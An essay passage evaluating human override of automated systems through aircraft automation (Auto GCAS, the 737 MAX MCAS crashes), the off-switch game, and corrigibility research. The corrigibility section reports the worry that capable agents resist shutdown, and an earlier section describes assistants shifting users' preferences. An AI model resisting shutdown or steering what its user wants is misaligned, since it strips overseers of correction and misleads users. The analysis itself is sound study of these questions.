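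The rule exists because hesitation and disagreement can be fatal. In July 2002 a Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo jet collided over southern Germany. FlightGlobal reported that the accident revealed that countries gave pilots different instructions for when the controller and the system disagreed.

Some fighter aircraft have an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System that can act by itself. According to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, it first prompts the pilot to avoid the ground. If the pilot does nothing, it briefly takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and climbs. The email tool's setting four works the same way, but the aircraft system has a much shorter delay and a much better reason to act, since the pilot may be unconscious. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots since September 2014, and *Auto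 GCAS*, a page by its manufacturer Lockheed Martin, gives the number as 13.

Defence Blog reports that pilots can override this system too. Pilots who lose consciousness can't, and they owe their lives to its reliability and its very narrow job. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists the designers' three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Because non-interference ranks above preventing collisions, the system should not intervene when a pilot is flying low deliberately.

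These systems are a real but narrow exception to the demand that people be able to override everything effectively. Everyone involved wants to avoid a crash, instruments can measure how close it is, and the pilot gets control back within moments. Few decisions about email or software meet those conditions, and a refund, for example, is rarely too urgent to wait ten seconds for an answer.

The Boeing 737 MAX had the opposite problem, because its safety depended on pilots quickly overriding a program. The aircraft's new engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the US accident investigation agency NTSB, pilots could stop or reverse each movement with switches on the control wheel.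 But if a sensor still indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

In October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave false readings, causing MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time, but the last few times only partly. All 189 people on board died. A different crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. That captain used the cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's motor, and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight and landed. The earlier crew had removed the program's ability to move the stabiliser, instead of reversing its outputs one at a time as the crew from Jakarta did.

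People can also withdraw permission too late. In March 2019 the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines flight appear to have used the cutout switches, but the stabiliser was already so far out of position that they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. Judging by the flight data, the motor was later reconnected. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond at once. The NTSB found that the company's simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. Regulators had made similar assumptions. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* reports that an international panel questioned whether pilots notice a fault within one second and correct it within three. According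 to Business Jet Traveler, a US House of Representatives report found that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and that Boeing had not told airline pilots that MCAS existed.

Before the aircraft could fly again, the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system not depend on how quickly the crew performs an emergency procedure. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once per event and stops before it can overpower the pilots. The pilots kept their switches, but the design no longer relies on them reacting quickly.

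### Influence, dependence and outsiders

In the off-switch game, U stays the same whatever the robot proposes. Neth notes that a real proposal might change what Alice wants, and that an assistant might have an incentive to make her preferences easier to satisfy. People who wrote about social media with a biased assistant could ignore every suggestion, but their opinions still shifted. If a tool has changed what its user wants, the user will see no reason to override it.

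Information from outside the tool can help with this problem, though no button can solve it. A nurse can examine the patient and write down a priority before looking at the tool's ranking. A translator can decide whether she wants a job before reading the tool's draft acceptance. Doing this every time would cancel much of the tool's benefit, but doing it in one case in twenty would at least show how often the person's judgment differs from the tool's.

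Dependence is another loss that a check of single outputs misses. Suppose an agent makes 60 changes to a company's software each day, and a developer would need half an hour to write any one of them by hand. She can reject any single change and write her own version, but replacing all 60 would take her 30 hours, so she still depends on the agent. A defender of the override test could also require the company to switch the agent off for a day every few months to see whether the work continues. That would test for dependence, but the result would reflect the company as much as the tool.

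The argument from premises also leaves out everyone except the user. Suppose the action in the worked example always earns the user 10, but one time in ten a stranger loses 60. The combined total is still +10 or −50. A faultless user who considers only their own interests now approves every request, so asking is worth 4, the same as not asking. The override works perfectly but doesn't protect the stranger. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a single human and left adding a second to future work.

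Most users care about strangers to some extent, and many would refuse if the prompt mentioned the loss. Where that is not enough, someone who represents the stranger needs a veto, or the tool needs tighter limits. Giving every affected person a veto would be impractical, since a hospital could not run a queue if each patient had to agree to everyone else's place in it.

### When a system might not accept correction

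Every kind of override assumes that the system will comply. Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) traces the term to a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues. The worry is that a capable agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", meaning that an agent cannot reach its goal after it is shut down.

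*Corrigibility Transformation* also lists three requirements that Carey and Everitt proposed in 2023. The agent should shut down when asked, keep people informed enough to know when to ask, and make sure that stopping does no harm. All three matter for ordinary software too. For example, an agent that stops when asked but leaves a company's files half moved meets the first requirement but not the third.

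The off-switch game suggests that leaving a system uncertain about what people want can make it corrigible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that too much uncertainty makes a system useless, because it can no longer tell which action to propose. Other researchers have tried to avoid depending on uncertainty. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of action that last equally long. Such an agent could prefer a good hour's work to a bad one, but would have no preference between one hour's work and two. He proves that, under further conditions, it would ignore how likely an early or late shutdown is when choosing what to do. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of goals guarantees corrigibility in a version of the off-switch game where both sides have limited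 information.

These proofs concern idealised agents. Neth points out that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to the decision rules in such theorems. A proof can therefore guide designers, but it does not show that a particular product will stop when told to.

Pressing the stop button once in a demonstration is weak evidence that an override works. The tester should press it during long and difficult tasks, and check that people can also stop the system from outside, without its cooperation. Corrigibility makes an override work, but it cannot make up for the person's mistakes, because even a perfectly corrigible agent would accept a foolish correction as readily as a wise one.

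### Five rival tests

Someone who doubts the override test could judge a tool in at least five other ways:

- **Reliability:** how rarely its outputs are wrong in the conditions where people use it
- **Reversibility:** whether someone can undo its effects at an acceptable cost
- **Bounded scope:** whether its access limits the harm it can do when it goes wrong
- **Intelligibility:** whether people can tell what it is doing, and why, in time to respond
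- **Contestability:** whether the people it affects can get a wrong result changed

The repairs to the 737 MAX relied on several of these. The second sensor made MCAS more reliable, and the limits on its movements narrowed its scope. A warning that the sensors disagree, which had not worked on every aircraft, became standard and made a sensor fault more intelligible. Contestability played no part, because an appeal comes too late in an emergency.

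Three tools show how the tests differ: the email tool that confirms appointments for the injured translator, a coding agent that asks before every command but has full access to a live database with no separate backup, and the hospital's triage tool, whose ranking the nurse has a minute to change.

| Test | Appointment tool | Coding agent | Triage tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override of every output | fails, as nobody can unsend a message | passes on paper | passes on paper |
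| Reliability | probably passes, as the task is simple | doubtful | unknown without a trial |
| Reversibility | mostly passes, as a second email can move an appointment | fails | passes until the delay harms the patient |
| Bounded scope | passes | fails | passes, though the queue can decide who lives |
| Intelligibility | passes | fails for users who can't read the commands | fails if the nurse can't see the reasons |
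| Contestability | passes, as the other person can reply | fails for the customers in the database | passes, but usually too late |

Read literally, the override test gives the wrong results for these tools. It rejects the appointment tool, which plainly suits its user, and accepts the coding agent and the triage tool, which could do the most damage. A stricter version that required an effective override would reject the coding agent for most users, and probably the triage tool, but it would still wrongly reject the appointment tool.

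None of the rival tests could replace override on its own. A reliable tool can still have the wrong aim, as with the shop's recommendations, which are tuned to sell as much as possible. Contestability does the most for outsiders, but it usually begins after the harm is done. Intelligibility achieves little if a nurse understands exactly why the tool gave a patient a low priority but is forbidden to change it.

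Bounded scope and reversibility come closest to sorting the three tools correctly, and an engineer can check both before anyone uses the tool. Anthropic combines them when it grades harm from 0 to 10. A reversible action confined to the user's own workspace scores 0, and an irreversible one that affects a whole company, such as leaking all its source code, scores 10. Clear limits also help people plan. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes a theoretical robot designed to preserve people's ability to reach their goals. Where it could, it would make binding commitments about its future behaviour so that people would know how it would respond. But a narrow scope is not always safe. For example, the triage tool only orders a queue, but a wrong order can lead to a patient's death.

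People therefore don't need to be able to override every output. The translator can do without an override for her appointments, and so can a fighter pilot who has lost consciousness. Two narrower powers are much harder to give up. Someone must be able to withdraw a tool's permission to act, and a competent person should be able to refuse a serious, irreversible action beforehand whenever it can wait. An override is also not sufficient, since the Lion Air crew could reverse every movement MCAS made and their plane still crashed.

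The test is most useful as a diagnosis. A buyer can ask who could replace each of a tool's outputs, until when, and with what information. With the coding agent, the only safeguard against permanent loss of the customer records is one unreadable request, so the company needs a backup or should take away the agent's access. With the triage tool, a nurse has a minute to notice a possible heart attack, so the hospital could require a second look at every patient with chest pain. With the appointment tool, nobody can unsend the message, but the translator can decide that this is acceptable.
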